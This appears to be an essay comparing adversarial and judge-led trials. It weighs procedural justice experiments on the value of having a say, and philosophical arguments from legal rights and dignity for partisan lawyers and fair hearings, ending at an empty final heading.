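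How much accuracy matters seems to depend mostly on who suffers from a mistake. The bakery can give up a week's penalty, but it has no right to give up the insurer's money, and the father and the prosecution can't agree to let a killer go free. In cases like the last two, settling the dispute isn't enough, so it still matters whether partisans or judges find more facts.

The limits on the search for truth do not by themselves favour the adversarial process, since several continental countries also exclude illegally obtained evidence. If two procedures protect the same rights, the more accurate one is better, other things being equal. If the adversarial trial were less accurate, it would then need a different defence, such as people's right to control how their own case is presented.

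## Why does having a say make a procedure seem fair?

People appear to want some control over how a court hears their case, even when it doesn't help them win. Much of the evidence comes from research that Thibaut and Walker began and called procedural justice. This research measures how fair people think a procedure is, not how accurate it is.

### Trials with assigned verdicts

In one experiment that Diamond and Zeisel describe in their review, participants faced a charge of business espionage. Some had reason to think they were guilty, some had reason to think they were innocent, and the rest didn't know. After an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial, they were found guilty or not guilty. Both the participants and the observers preferred the adversarial trial.

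Lind, Kurtz and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, looked more closely at losers in *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* (1980). The researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe that they faced a charge of wrongdoing, and each student knew he was innocent. Students who had an adversarial trial thought both the procedure and the verdict were fairer than students who had a nonadversarial trial did. They also thought the verdict was more satisfying, more accurate and less biased.

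The students were wrong about accuracy. The experimenters assigned the verdicts, and every student was innocent, so every guilty verdict was wrong under either procedure. People can therefore believe that one procedure's verdicts are more accurate when they aren't.

Thibaut and Walker tested whether people prefer whichever procedure suits their side. Students preferred the adversarial procedure whichever side they were on, and also when they didn't yet know their side. Testing them before they knew drew on an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing how they stood to gain or lose.

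### Which part do people like?

An adversarial trial differs from an official inquiry in several ways, and people may not care about all of them. In *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, LaTour (1978) added the differences one at a time. He had 99 male undergraduates, who thought they were innocent, each stand trial under one of four procedures while 124 other people observed.

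| Procedure | Lawyers | Whom they serve | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single investigator | One | The court | The court |
| Double investigator | Two | The court | The court |
| Assigned adversary | Two | One party each | The court |
| Choice adversary | Two | One party each | The parties |

Only a procedure with all three adversarial features left defendants significantly more satisfied than the single investigator did. The same was true of their satisfaction with guilty verdicts. For observers, only the second lawyer made a significant difference. Both defendants and observers thought better of the verdict and the procedure when the verdict was innocent.

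Diamond and Zeisel instead report that each feature raised defendants' satisfaction by the same amount. Both descriptions can be true, because LaTour had only about 25 defendants for each procedure. If each feature added 0.4 points to the average rating, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of a full point or more, it could miss the effect of one feature (0.4) or two (0.8) but would probably detect the effect of all three (1.2).

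LaTour thought the opportunity to present evidence probably explained why people liked some procedures more than others. This is close to what Thibaut and Walker meant by process control. But a defendant who chooses his own lawyer may also trust that lawyer more.

### Preferences in other countries

Diamond and Zeisel found it impressive that students in France and Germany preferred the adversarial procedure, as students in England and the United States did. Americans' preference for adversarial trials may therefore not be only because they grow up with them. Lind, Erickson and colleagues (1978), in *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution*, ran an experiment in the same four countries. They asked 178 people to rate four procedures for fairness and for how much control each role had, with about half imagining they were the defendant and half the plaintiff.

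The law professor and psychologist Robert MacCoun reviewed three decades of this research in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005). He concludes from the European replications that familiarity alone doesn't explain the preference. But it has exceptions besides the Dutch participants whom Anderson and Otto studied. People in Asian countries tend to divide their support between adversarial procedure and mediation. Disputants also often prefer to keep control of the outcome when they have a strong bargaining position or when a court fight would damage a relationship they need.

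Students may also be unrepresentative. Diamond and Zeisel wondered whether college-educated people are less willing than others to hand power to a third party.

The inquisitorial procedures in these experiments also gave people little chance to speak. In one version, the judge learned about the case only by questioning the parties, and he decided when he had heard enough. MacCoun reports that people rate judge-led procedures more favourably when the parties have a chance to speak. Thibaut and Walker compared active and passive judges in an adversarial trial. They expected an active judge to make participants feel less in control, but he had no effect on how just participants thought the procedure was. A court could therefore give people much of what they want without leaving the whole presentation to partisan lawyers.

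### Control or respect?

People judge a procedure fairer when they can state their case. Researchers call this the voice effect and have two main explanations for it.

Thibaut and Walker's explanation is instrumental. People want a say because it helps them get the result they want. Suppose two drivers disagree about who dented whose door. If they bargain, they control both the arguments (process control) and the outcome (decision control). A mediator takes over some of the discussion but can't impose a settlement. The drivers give up decision control but keep process control in an adversarial court, and they give up both before a purely inquisitorial judge. Once a driver can no longer refuse a bad result, presenting his own evidence is the best remaining way to avoid one.

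Allan Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler proposed a relational explanation in 1988. People depend on groups that can neglect or exclude them, so they look for signs of their standing in the group. A judge who listens to the driver shows him that he is a respected member of the community, whatever she then decides. In the later version of their theory, people pay attention to whether the procedure is neutral, whether the authority is trustworthy, and whether it treats them with politeness and dignity.

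If this is right, fair treatment should matter less to people who don't care about belonging to the group. MacCoun describes a survey of union members from several ethnic groups who had been in conflict with their supervisors. Those who thought the procedure was fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decision. The exception was people who identified strongly with their ethnic minority and weakly with American society. The instrumental explanation doesn't predict this, because a fair hearing should be just as useful to someone who feels like an outsider.

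### Speaking when it is too late

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tried to separate the two explanations in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. They gave 179 undergraduates a task, and an experimenter set a goal for how much each should do. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. The researchers also varied whether students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none.

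Students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure was the fairest, followed by students who spoke only afterward and then students who never spoke. Relevant information also made the procedure seem fairer. The students' sense of control explained only part of the effect of having a say.

The students valued speaking even after the decision, when it could no longer change the result. This supports the relational explanation, because people who wanted a say only for its influence would see no value in speaking then. The students valued speaking before the decision more, which suggests that they cared about influence too. This evidence is not conclusive, because asking for someone's opinion before deciding is also more respectful than asking afterwards.

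A defender of the instrumental explanation could reply that the students who spoke after the decision may still have hoped to affect the outcome. In other experiments, people who spoke after a decision often believed they might. But the students' answers to questions about control didn't account for the whole effect, so the reply works only if those questions missed some of that hope.

### Do people expect to win?

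Researchers argued about the instrumental explanation for decades before anyone asked people with and without a say how likely they were to win. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) did this with a creativity contest in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*. Participants listed unusual uses for a cardboard box, and half of them would win a prize. Some then explained in writing why their ideas deserved to win, while others wrote about their hometowns.

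In the first experiment, with 129 students, those who had a say rated the procedure fairer, at an average of 6.88 out of 8 compared with 6.48. They were also more confident of winning. This was partly an illusion, because only half the group could win and a say couldn't improve everyone's chances. But their confidence didn't explain the higher fairness ratings, since people who expected to win were hardly more likely than others to call the contest fair (the correlation was 0.04).

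The second experiment had 355 participants and two groups without a say. One group learned that judges normally ask for an explanation but that its members wouldn't be able to give one. The other group heard nothing about explanations. In the table, 0 is the average expectation of winning across all participants, and the other two measures run from 1 to 8.

| | Had a say | Nobody mentioned a say | Openly refused a say |
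|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 6.58 | 6.28 | 6.09 |
| Feeling valued by the experimenter | 5.63 | 5.49 | 5.23 |
| Expectation of winning | 0.26 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

People whom the experimenter refused a say rated the procedure least fair, although they were, if anything, a little more confident than people who were told nothing about having a say. Feeling valued helped to explain why those who were refused gave lower ratings than people who had a say, but it didn't explain the gap between people who had a say and people who were told nothing. Part of the voice effect may therefore be a reaction to an insult, which would make the effect larger in experiments that openly refuse people a say.

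The support for the relational explanation is weaker than it looks from the figures. The researchers asked participants whether the experimenter cared about them and, at about the same time, whether he had treated them fairly. These questions are so similar that anyone who liked the experimenter would probably answer yes to both.

What people value in a procedure may also change during a case. MacCoun reports a 1999 study by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which participants chose a procedure according to the result they hoped for, but judged it afterwards by how they had been treated. He thinks it is hard to say which standard reflects what people really want.

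### What real litigants do

In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to clear a backlog of court cases by sending car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration. The parties had to take part, but they could reject the arbitrator's decision and go to trial. MacCoun and his colleagues found that the share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, while the share that went to trial hardly changed. Cases also took longer to finish. In surveys, litigants said their main reason for wanting a hearing was to tell their side of the story, ahead of winning or saving money.

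MacCoun thinks these people were "voting with their feet" for a hearing. Some litigants may also have refused to settle because they hoped for a better result, and a cheap hearing made it less risky to turn down a poor offer.

In a study of arbitration in US federal courts, whether litigants accepted the decision was more closely related to how fair they thought the procedure was (a coefficient of 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). This comparison may make procedure look more important than it is, because the size of an award is a poor measure of how good the result was. An award of $50,000 would please a plaintiff who expected $20,000 but not one who expected $200,000.

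Criminal defendants also care about more than their sentences. Tyler's *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience* (1984) studied defendants in a court in Cook County, Illinois, and found that fair treatment predicted their satisfaction with the courts better than either the result or how fair they thought the result was.

Larger reviews suggest this pattern is common. MacCoun cites an analysis of 45 studies, many of them about workplaces, which found that the fairness of a procedure typically matters most when people are unhappy with the outcome, as litigants who have just lost are.

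In a survey of Californians who had dealt with the police or the courts, trusting the authorities and feeling fairly treated were more strongly related to willingness to accept the outcome (0.46 and 0.32) than to a direct measure of compliance with the law (0.12 and 0.06).

### When a chance to speak isn't enough

Giving people a say can backfire if nobody seems to listen. In an experiment that Folger and colleagues published in 1979, people who had a say and then learned that a peer also thought the decision was unfair were more dissatisfied than people who had no say. People who state their case and lose may conclude that the decision-maker ignored them, whereas people who never spoke can suppose that the decision-maker didn't know their views.

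MacCoun describes a Los Angeles strip club owner whose lawyer spoke for him before the city council. The council members visibly ignored the presentation and ruled against the owner. A California appeal court later said that citizens have a right to courteous treatment. The owner formally had his say, but that probably did little to persuade him that the process was fair.

People may not want to speak to some authorities. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which how much people wanted to state a grievance depended on characteristics of the authority who would hear it.

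Who does the talking also matters. In LaTour's experiment, lawyers controlled the presentation, whereas participants in the creativity contest wrote their own explanations. Researchers often treat both as voice, but they are different experiences. A defendant in an adversarial trial may sit silently for days while his lawyer speaks. If he testifies, he answers the lawyers' questions rather than telling the story as he likes. His lawyer may present the case far better than he could, which is what he should want if the instrumental explanation is right. If the relational explanation is right, he has more reason to want to speak to the judge himself.

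The continental criminal trial has an advantage here, since it may give the defendant more opportunity to speak even though it gives his lawyer less control. Diamond and Zeisel note that the trial begins with the judge examining the defendant, who may stay silent but usually answers. The defendant may also make a statement at the end.

Trust in judges may matter even more than either kind of voice. Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy*, analysed a nationally representative survey of Americans. Belief that the courts were legitimate was most strongly related to whether people thought judges were trustworthy and cared about the public, and less strongly to whether they thought courts made decisions fairly, which included letting people have their say. A considerate judge can earn that trust under either system.

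### Can a court manufacture fairness?

A colleague of MacCoun's watched lawyers negotiate a settlement in front of a judge, without their clients. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, brought her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then agreed to the settlement.

The lawyers had negotiated the terms before she spoke. If she mainly wanted someone in authority to listen, she got that. But if she thought her story might affect the amount, the judge misled her, however kindly he meant it. Her consent looks the same in both cases, and so would her answer to a survey question about fairness.

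The main objection to defending a legal procedure by its perceived fairness is that an authority that can make people feel they have had a fair hearing may not need to give them a fair result. MacCoun recalls an insurance executive who asked how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal so that fewer customers would contest the company's decisions. In 1952, the sociologist Erving Goffman similarly described how confidence tricksters "cool the mark out" by helping the victim accept his loss, so that he goes home quietly.

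Experiments suggest that having a say can make people overestimate a procedure's accuracy or their own chances of success. The innocent students whom Lind and colleagues put on trial thought verdicts were more accurate after an adversarial trial, though the experimenters had assigned the verdicts. Participants in the creativity contest thought having a say improved their chances, even though it couldn't have done so for all of them. In Tyler and Sevier's survey, people's beliefs about how well courts treat the public were linked to their beliefs about how often verdicts are accurate. Good treatment may sometimes accompany accurate verdicts, but it doesn't guarantee them.

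A fair procedure reassures people less when they have another way of knowing the truth. In an experiment by Skitka and Houston, participants who received independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought his conviction was unfair, however fair the prosecution and trial had been. When the evidence was ambiguous, the procedure did affect what participants thought of the verdict. A procedure that seems fair may therefore be most persuasive when the public can't tell whether the court was right.

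More studies of the same kind would not answer the objection. *Procedural Justice Perceptions, Legitimacy Beliefs, and Compliance with the Law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combines 196 results from 64 studies. Each result relates people's views of procedures or authorities to their other views or to their compliance with the law. None of these results can show that the procedures deserved people's approval.

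Tyler has said that his research is neutral about how good the existing legal system is and whether people ought to be more or less satisfied with it. The research is still valuable, because a court needs people to accept its decisions without force. A judge who wants losing parties to do so has good reason to let them speak and to show that she has listened. But their acceptance doesn't prove that she decided correctly.

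MacCoun suggests that researchers compare what people believe about a procedure with how it produces its results. An experimenter could give everyone the same opportunity to speak to decision-makers who all listen politely, but have only some of the decision-makers use what they hear. If the people who were ignored rated the procedure as fair as the others did, people's sense of fairness would not protect them from a court that only pretends to listen.

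## Does partisan representation protect a person's legal rights?

People can leave court satisfied with the hearing and still lose something that the law entitled them to keep. The rights rationale is about what they keep, whatever they feel about the procedure. Its main argument has four steps:

1. People have legal rights, against the state and against each other.
2. Most people can't assert those rights without help, because they don't know what the rights are or how to raise them in court.
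3. A helper who also served the court would sometimes give up the client's rights to reach what he thought was the right result.
4. So only a partisan advocate makes a person's rights secure.

Few critics dispute the first two steps. A tenant who stopped paying rent when her heating failed may have a good defence against eviction, but she needs somebody to tell her that the heating failure matters to her case. The argument depends on the third step and on the word "only" in the fourth.

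### Lawyers who also serve the state

Freedman treats the American adversary system as a set of constitutional rights, not just a way to settle disputes. These include trial by jury, the right to call and confront witnesses, and the right to make the government prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. He thinks the right to counsel is especially valuable because people need a lawyer to assert their other rights.

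Some of his evidence for the third step comes from countries where defence lawyers served the state. When China tried the "Gang of Four", Mao Zedong's widow, Jiang Qing, asked for a lawyer who would assert her innocence, but her lawyer, Ma Rongjie, said this was impossible. He and the other defence lawyers investigated nothing, called no witnesses and never met their clients. In a Bulgarian treason trial, the defence lawyer told the court that he had to help the prosecution find the objective truth, and then ridiculed his own client's defence. The authorities executed the client and later found that the verdict had been a mistake.

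These governments controlled the courts as well as the lawyers, so even a loyal advocate might have achieved little. An example from the United States is more useful because it suggests that investigators can neglect the rights of the people they investigate even without a dictatorship directing them. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, created an office to judge charges of scientific fraud. The scientists who designed it wanted to keep lawyers and legal procedure out. According to Freedman, the office did irreparable damage to reputations and careers. Its first head admitted that he had not understood the importance of "fair play and all that", and a former director of the Institutes came to think that an adversarial system was necessary.

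Partisan lawyers may also protect people who never go to court. Freedman quotes the writer Jethro Lieberman, who considers it a strength of American courts that most defendants are guilty. The reasoning is that prosecutors hesitate to charge people they know to be innocent because they expect the defence to fight hard. This is hard to test, because nobody can count the people prosecutors would otherwise have charged. The threat of a hard-fought trial is also weaker when prosecutors can expect a guilty plea.

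### Landsman's slow procedure and Fried's friend

In *Decline of the Adversary System*, Stephan Landsman (1980) argues that adversarial methods are particularly well suited to protecting individual rights. He means the whole adversarial procedure, including the appeal courts that oversee it, not just the partisan lawyers.

Landsman regards this procedure as deliberately slow. Delay may help the tenant by giving her time to learn her rights, but it hurts a worker waiting for unpaid wages. Landsman suggests letting litigants choose the procedure that suits them. That would work when both sides want the same one, but a landlord who wants his flat back will seldom choose the procedure his tenant prefers.

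In "The Lawyer as Friend" (1976), the law professor Charles Fried defended partisan lawyers without appealing to the results courts produce. He compared the lawyer to a "special purpose friend". According to *Kennedy Tribute for Fried* (2025), he wrote that "[j]ustice is not all" and that people may reserve part of their concern and give it to whomever they choose. In his view, a lawyer may therefore put a client's interests ahead of other people's, as a friend would.

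Fried's comparison of lawyers to friends explains why a lawyer may take a client's side, but not why he may harm other people. I may help a friend in trouble with my own money, but not with my neighbour's. Luban argues that nothing about the lawyer-client relationship is intrinsically good, because some clients want bad things and helping them can limit other people's freedom. Friendship is also a poor basis for a right to a lawyer, since nobody has to befriend a stranger. Spaulding notes that, in practice, lawyers choose clients mainly by the clients' ability to pay.

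### Getting more than the client's due

Luban's central objection is that an advocate pursues whatever the client can get, even after the client's rights are safe. This may be more than the client has a right to, and getting it may defeat the opponent's rights.

Suppose a plumber does $6,000 of work for a customer, who admits to his lawyer that he owes the money. The plumber sues shortly before the deadline for such claims, but his messenger leaves the court papers at the customer's old address. The customer hears about the suit anyway, but his lawyer waits until the deadline has passed, then asks the court to dismiss the claim because the papers went to the wrong address. The court agrees, and it is too late for the plumber to sue again.

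The customer had a right to proper notice so that he could prepare a defence. He knew about the suit in time to prepare one, and his only defence was the address. The lawyer saved him $6,000 he owed and defeated the plumber's right to be paid.

A defender of the lawyer could reasonably reply that rules about time limits and delivery are law too, so the customer only used a legal right, though he still had no moral right to the money. But that reply wouldn't cover a case in which the papers went to the right address and the lawyer sent the plumber so many demands for documents that he gave up and settled for $2,000. No rule would entitle the customer to that $4,000 discount, and he would get it because the plumber couldn't afford to keep fighting.

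An advocate protects rights when he stops the other side from taking more than it is entitled to, but he uses many of the same skills when he violates rights by taking too much for his own client. Whether partisan representation protects rights on balance depends a good deal on who is facing whom.

### An accused person against the state

Luban, like many critics of partisan lawyering, makes an exception for criminal defence. The state has police, laboratories and the power to imprison people, and it may abuse that power. If a defence lawyer wins more than his client deserves, the loss usually falls on the public rather than on one opponent.

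Partisan lawyers can also discover rights that their clients don't know about. Freedman explains that the American Bar Association's standards for criminal lawyers require a defence lawyer to investigate even if the client has confessed to him and wants to plead guilty. The client may be mistaken about the law, as when a man who killed an attacker believes he is a murderer but the killing was legally self-defence. A lawyer who thought his job was to help the court might accept the confession without investigating.

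*The Ethics of Criminal Defense*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, notes the "striking consistency" with which critics make this exception, and argues that their usual reasons don't justify it. Those reasons fit best when the accused is poor and nobody else will take his side. They fit less well when an overworked prosecutor faces a rich company charged with dumping chemicals, or when a defense lawyer makes a truthful victim look like a liar, which harms a particular person as well as the public.

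### Two private parties of equal means

Suppose two firms of similar size disagree about a bill. The correct figure is $60,000, and a good lawyer can move the result by $15,000 in his client's favour. If only the debtor has a lawyer, the court awards $45,000, and if only the creditor has one, it awards $75,000. If both have lawyers, their efforts cancel out and the court awards the correct $60,000. But if each firm pays its own lawyer $10,000, the creditor ends up with $50,000 and the debtor spends $70,000 in total.

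Each firm here needs a partisan lawyer largely because the other firm has one. The example doesn't show that the firms would be better off if neither had a lawyer, since they might still try to cheat each other. But the argument from rights is weaker in such cases, because neither firm is alone against the state, and a procedure that gave both lawyers less influence over the result could protect both firms' rights at a lower cost.

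### A company against one person

If the creditor in that dispute is a company and the debtor is a person who can't afford a lawyer, the company can collect $15,000 more than it has a right to. In that case, partisan representation makes the person's rights less secure. Freedman acknowledges that the US Constitution doesn't necessarily require the state to pay for a lawyer in a civil case, although a court may not arbitrarily refuse to hear a lawyer a party has hired.

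Freedman replies that individuals and minorities need partisan lawyers in civil cases because they are weak. Civil lawsuits have helped minorities, women, consumers and tenants, and powerful people don't usually negotiate unless they might lose in court. Virginia tried to stop lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, from seeking clients for school desegregation suits, but the US Supreme Court protected them in *NAACP v. Button* (1963). The Court later extended similar protection to unions that found lawyers for injured workers. Freedman adds that a landmark ruling, such as one that gives tenants a right to a habitable home, means little until lawyers enforce it in ordinary cases.

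He also doubts that a country with fewer lawyers has less conflict. He cites a 1991 *New York Times* report that many Japanese with grievances, such as traffic accident victims, hired gangsters to collect damages for a percentage, partly because lawyers were scarce.

All this is a good reason to give the person a lawyer, but it doesn't answer Luban's objection, because it doesn't justify either side's lawyer in taking more than the client is due. The rights that Freedman celebrates also belong to the company. In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), an employer sued a waitress for libel during a campaign to form a union, and demanded $500,000 in punitive damages along with other relief. A labour judge found that the employer was retaliating against her and that her statements were true. Freedman reports that the Supreme Court nevertheless reinstated the suit, because the Constitution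 protects a suit with a reasonable basis even if the motive is malicious. He presents the decision as support for the right to sue, but it left a waitress who was paid by the hour to defend herself against her employer's lawyers.

### Would other arrangements protect rights as well?

Luban describes several arrangements with less partisan lawyers or none, which test the claim that only partisan representation protects a person's legal rights. In one, a panel of three judges hears the case, and two of them investigate for the parties. Freedman describes a conference, mostly of American lawyers and judges, that considered something similar, chiefly for criminal cases. The court would have employed the advocates and assigned each a side. The participants dropped the idea because they feared that separating advocates from clients "might beget worse".

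Under the panel, a client couldn't choose or dismiss the judge who investigated for him, and telling her a secret would be risky. She might also hesitate to complain that another judge on the panel had treated him unfairly. These drawbacks are serious for someone who says that the police or the court violated his rights, though the two firms with a disputed bill could probably accept them.

Another of Luban's alternatives is an investigating judge. Freedman relies here on a 1977 study of France, Italy and Germany by Abraham Goldstein and Martin Marcus, who found that judges depended heavily on police files and that defence lawyers rarely investigated. He also quotes the law professor Bostjan Zupancic, who had clerked for investigating magistrates in Yugoslavia and wrote that someone who starts with only a police report and a prosecutor's request "cannot but be partial". The 1977 study is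 old, and Langbein and Lloyd Weinreb, another critic of American procedure, replied that its descriptions were "substantially misleading".

Goldstein and Marcus also found that "genuine probing trials" took place in the few cases where the defence lawyer was active. Freedman counts this as evidence for the adversarial process, but these were continental trials run by judges. The finding suggests that an accused person needs a loyal and energetic lawyer, not that the lawyers must control the evidence. A country could accept the first three steps of the argument from rights and still let a judge run the trial.

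The mildest alternative, which resembles Frankel's proposal, keeps partisan lawyers but makes them reveal facts that help the other side. Clients may then tell their lawyers less. Suppose the reckless driver had drunk two beers and thinks this ruins his case. If his lawyer has to disclose it, the driver may keep quiet and never learn that he was under the legal limit. The prosecution could also get from the lawyer what it can't force the driver to say. Freedman complains that reformers tend to ignore such constitutional obstacles.

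The constitutional difficulty is much smaller in American civil cases, which already have pre-trial discovery. A duty to reveal unfavourable facts might well protect more rights there than it sacrificed. It wouldn't help the plumber, though, because his customer's lawyer won by using a rule, not by hiding a fact.

### Luban's pragmatic justification

Luban rejects the argument from rights along with the others. He would keep the adversary system only for the practical reason that it "seems to do as good a job as any" and replacing it would be an immense task with uncertain results.

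Freedman, who thinks far better of the adversarial system, gives some evidence that it would be hard to replace. German judges study law for several years, pass two examinations and spend two and a half years as apprentices, and their later promotion depends partly on how other judges rate them. The United States would have to build a similar profession. Even Langbein admitted that he might have qualms about choosing German procedure in Cook County, Illinois, where he thought judges were chosen with little regard for professional competence.

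Any country could cite the burden of changing its courts as a reason to keep them, so this argument would justify Germany's judge-led trials equally well. It also does very little to justify the conduct of the customer's lawyer to the plumber. Luban considers a pragmatic justification too weak to excuse serious wrongs, so he argues that a lawyer whose professional duty would require a serious wrong must become "a civil disobedient to professional rules".

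Spaulding points out that lawyers often have less drastic options. They can turn down clients, and the American Bar Association's model rules let them withdraw if they find a client's plans "repugnant". The rules also don't require lawyers to press for every advantage. But if one lawyer refuses to use the wrong address against the plumber, the customer can look for another who will. On Luban's view, the second lawyer would also be wrong to use it, at least if losing $6,000 would put the plumber out of business.

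## Does a fair hearing matter apart from its result?

According to the argument from legal rights, a lawyer is valuable for what he helps his client keep, such as a home, money or freedom. Such help would be unnecessary if a machine had all the facts and all the law and reached the correct verdict every time without hearing anyone. The reckless driver would receive a letter with a correct guilty verdict and the two-year sentence the law prescribes. He couldn't complain of a mistake, but he might still have lost something by not being heard.

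Solum (2004), an American law professor, imagines a similar case in which a secret tribunal convicts only the guilty but shuts the defendant out. This seems unfair to him, and he expects many people to agree. He finds it in some ways even more horrifying to let the defendant watch but make him stay silent. Letting an excluded defendant send in a statement would be an improvement, but he wouldn't know what he had to answer.

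In 1723 an English judge, Fortescue, said that God himself did not condemn Adam before asking for his defence. Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott (2021), in *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory*, quote him to illustrate how lawyers treat the duty to hear people as self-evident. An all-knowing God had nothing to learn from Adam's answer, so if he was right to ask, a hearing must have some value besides finding facts.

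These intuitions may be misleading. Real tribunals that hear nobody make terrible mistakes, and people may carry their distrust over to an imaginary one that makes none. Solum accepts that intuitions need reasons to support them.

### What the driver may have lost

In *Evaluating and Improving Legal Processes* (1974), the legal theorist Robert Summers argued that a procedure can be good or bad apart from its results. He called the standards for judging this "process values", which include participation, privacy and humane treatment. Suppose two police forces catch the same burglars, one by searching the suspects' homes and the other by searching every home in town. The second procedure is worse, although the results are identical. But someone who cares only about consequences can agree, because needless searches harm people. The driver's complaint is harder to explain in terms of consequences,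 since the machine did nothing to him except leave him out.

Jerry Mashaw, an administrative lawyer, tried to explain why a fair hearing matters apart from its result in "Administrative Due Process: The Quest for a Dignitary Theory" (1981). Due process is the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and Mashaw based it partly on respect for the people whom a decision affects. In a later passage that Solum quotes, he observes that people distinguish losing from being treated unfairly, which they connect with "not being taken seriously as persons". He admits that this feeling may be a delusion, because people who want a better result are used to presenting their demands as complaints about fairness.

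In *Trials and Punishments* (1986), the philosopher R. A. Duff argues that a criminal trial calls a person to answer a charge, as well as establishing whether the charge is true. The driver can admit what he did, deny it or justify it, and the court must try to justify its verdict to him. A defendant who is too ill to understand the proceedings can't answer the charge, which helps to explain why courts don't try him even when the evidence is overwhelming.

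Jeremy Waldron applies a similar idea to law in general. In "The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure" (2011), he contrasts applying a rule to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. Unlike the animal or the house, a person has his own view of what he did and can explain himself, so an official who applies the law to him has to listen.

A perfect machine might already have taken account of everything the driver could say. Duff and Waldron would have to answer that predicting someone's explanation is no substitute for letting him give it. A man who sells the family home without asking his wife wrongs her, even if he correctly predicted that she would agree. The comparison isn't exact, because the wife could have refused the sale, whereas the driver can't refuse his conviction.

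The philosopher Stuart Hampshire offers a reason that depends less on dignity. In *Justice Is Conflict* (1999), he argues that people will always disagree about what is good and just, but can share the principle of hearing the other side. They already follow it when they weigh opposing considerations in their own minds. His view casts doubt on the thought experiment. A "correct" finding about the car's speed is easy to understand, but it is less clear what would make a finding about careless driving correct if reasonable people disagree about how careful a driver should be. In that case, the driver has lost his chance to argue for a different standard.

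### Why obey a mistaken judgment?

Solum thinks dignity is too weak a basis for a right to a hearing, because he considers disrespect closer to bad manners than to a grave injury. He also argues that keeping someone out of a meeting insults him only if he had a right to attend, so the right must come from something other than dignity.

He bases it on the position of people who lose. Suppose a court orders a business owner to pay $60,000 that she doesn't owe. She can be forced to obey the judgment, but she also needs a reason to feel bound by it. Telling her that the court is right 95% of the time won't help, because she has good reason to think her case is in the other 5%. Telling her that most litigants leave satisfied won't help either.

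Solum answers that the judgment can bind her only if she had a chance to take part. Without that chance, she can always object that the court never considered her side. If she had the chance and didn't use it, that was her own choice. He compares this to laws imposed by a benevolent dictator, which lack legitimacy even if citizens would have voted for the same ones.

Solum's participation principle, which he proposes for civil disputes, therefore requires notice and an equal, meaningful opportunity to present evidence and arguments. He pairs it with an accuracy principle, under which procedures should maximize the chance of a legally correct result.

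This theory doesn't fit the perfect machine very well. The driver has no good reason to think the verdict is wrong, so he doesn't face the firm owner's problem. Solum also says that a hearing is meaningful only if something said in it can affect the decision. Nothing the driver said could improve a perfect verdict, so a hearing would either be meaningless by that standard or risk making the verdict worse.

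The theory is more convincing for real courts, which all make mistakes, but even there it addresses only part of the owner's complaint. If she explained why she didn't owe the money and the judge misunderstood, she can't complain that nobody heard her, but she still has to pay.

### Why a person might need an advocate

None of these arguments yet requires a lawyer. The philosopher Alan Donagan tried to supply the missing step in "Justifying Legal Practice in the Adversary System" (1983). His argument runs roughly as follows:

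1. We fail to respect a person if, on a serious matter, we refuse even provisionally to treat his account as given in good faith. This is true even if he has lied before.
2. Many people can't put their account into a form that a court can use.
3. So respect requires that somebody present it for them, whether or not that person believes it.

The tenant whose heating failed, for instance, may say only that the flat was freezing and she was angry. Her lawyer can turn that into a legal defence.

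Donagan's argument doesn't justify everything lawyers do for their clients. The customer who admitted that he owed the plumber $6,000 had no good-faith account of why he shouldn't pay, so respect for him did not require his lawyer to exploit the wrong address. A defendant who has privately confessed is a harder case, because he may have no honest story of innocence for his lawyer to tell.

Luban rejects most arguments for partisan lawyers but develops the one from dignity in *Legal Ethics and Human Dignity* (2007). He treats dignity as a matter of how people behave towards each other, rather than a mysterious property inside each person. Respecting someone's dignity means, at the least, not humiliating him. Everyone has his own life story, and a court that refuses to hear it treats his point of view as worthless. The argument also applies to a defendant who has confessed to his lawyer. If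 the lawyer passed the confession on, he would be using the client's trust to convict him, which would humiliate even a guilty man.

Spaulding accepts that dignity matters but thinks it gives lawyers little reason to abandon their traditional role. He argues that the violations of dignity that most concern Luban came from lawyers who had departed from that role, such as those who justified torture for the Bush administration.

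But a loyal lawyer can humiliate people, including his own client. Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three Americans with homemade bombs, didn't want a defence based on mental illness, but his lawyers planned to present him as seriously ill in the hope of saving his life. The judge refused to let Kaczynski represent himself, and Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998. The lawyers may well have served his interest in staying alive, but their defence would have replaced his account of himself with one he found degrading.

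Solum gives a milder example. A court appoints a guardian to handle a competent adult's dispute over a debt, and the guardian makes good decisions. If the adult loses and knows that the court made a mistake, he has reason to deny the judgment's legitimacy, because nobody let him run his own case. These examples suggest that a person needs some control over his advocate, however skilled and devoted the advocate is.

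Luban's argument about dignity applies to everyone in the courtroom. A lawyer who makes the truthful pedestrian look like a drunk humiliates her, and nothing in the argument makes the driver's dignity count for more than hers.

### Is a hearing worth only the mistakes it prevents?

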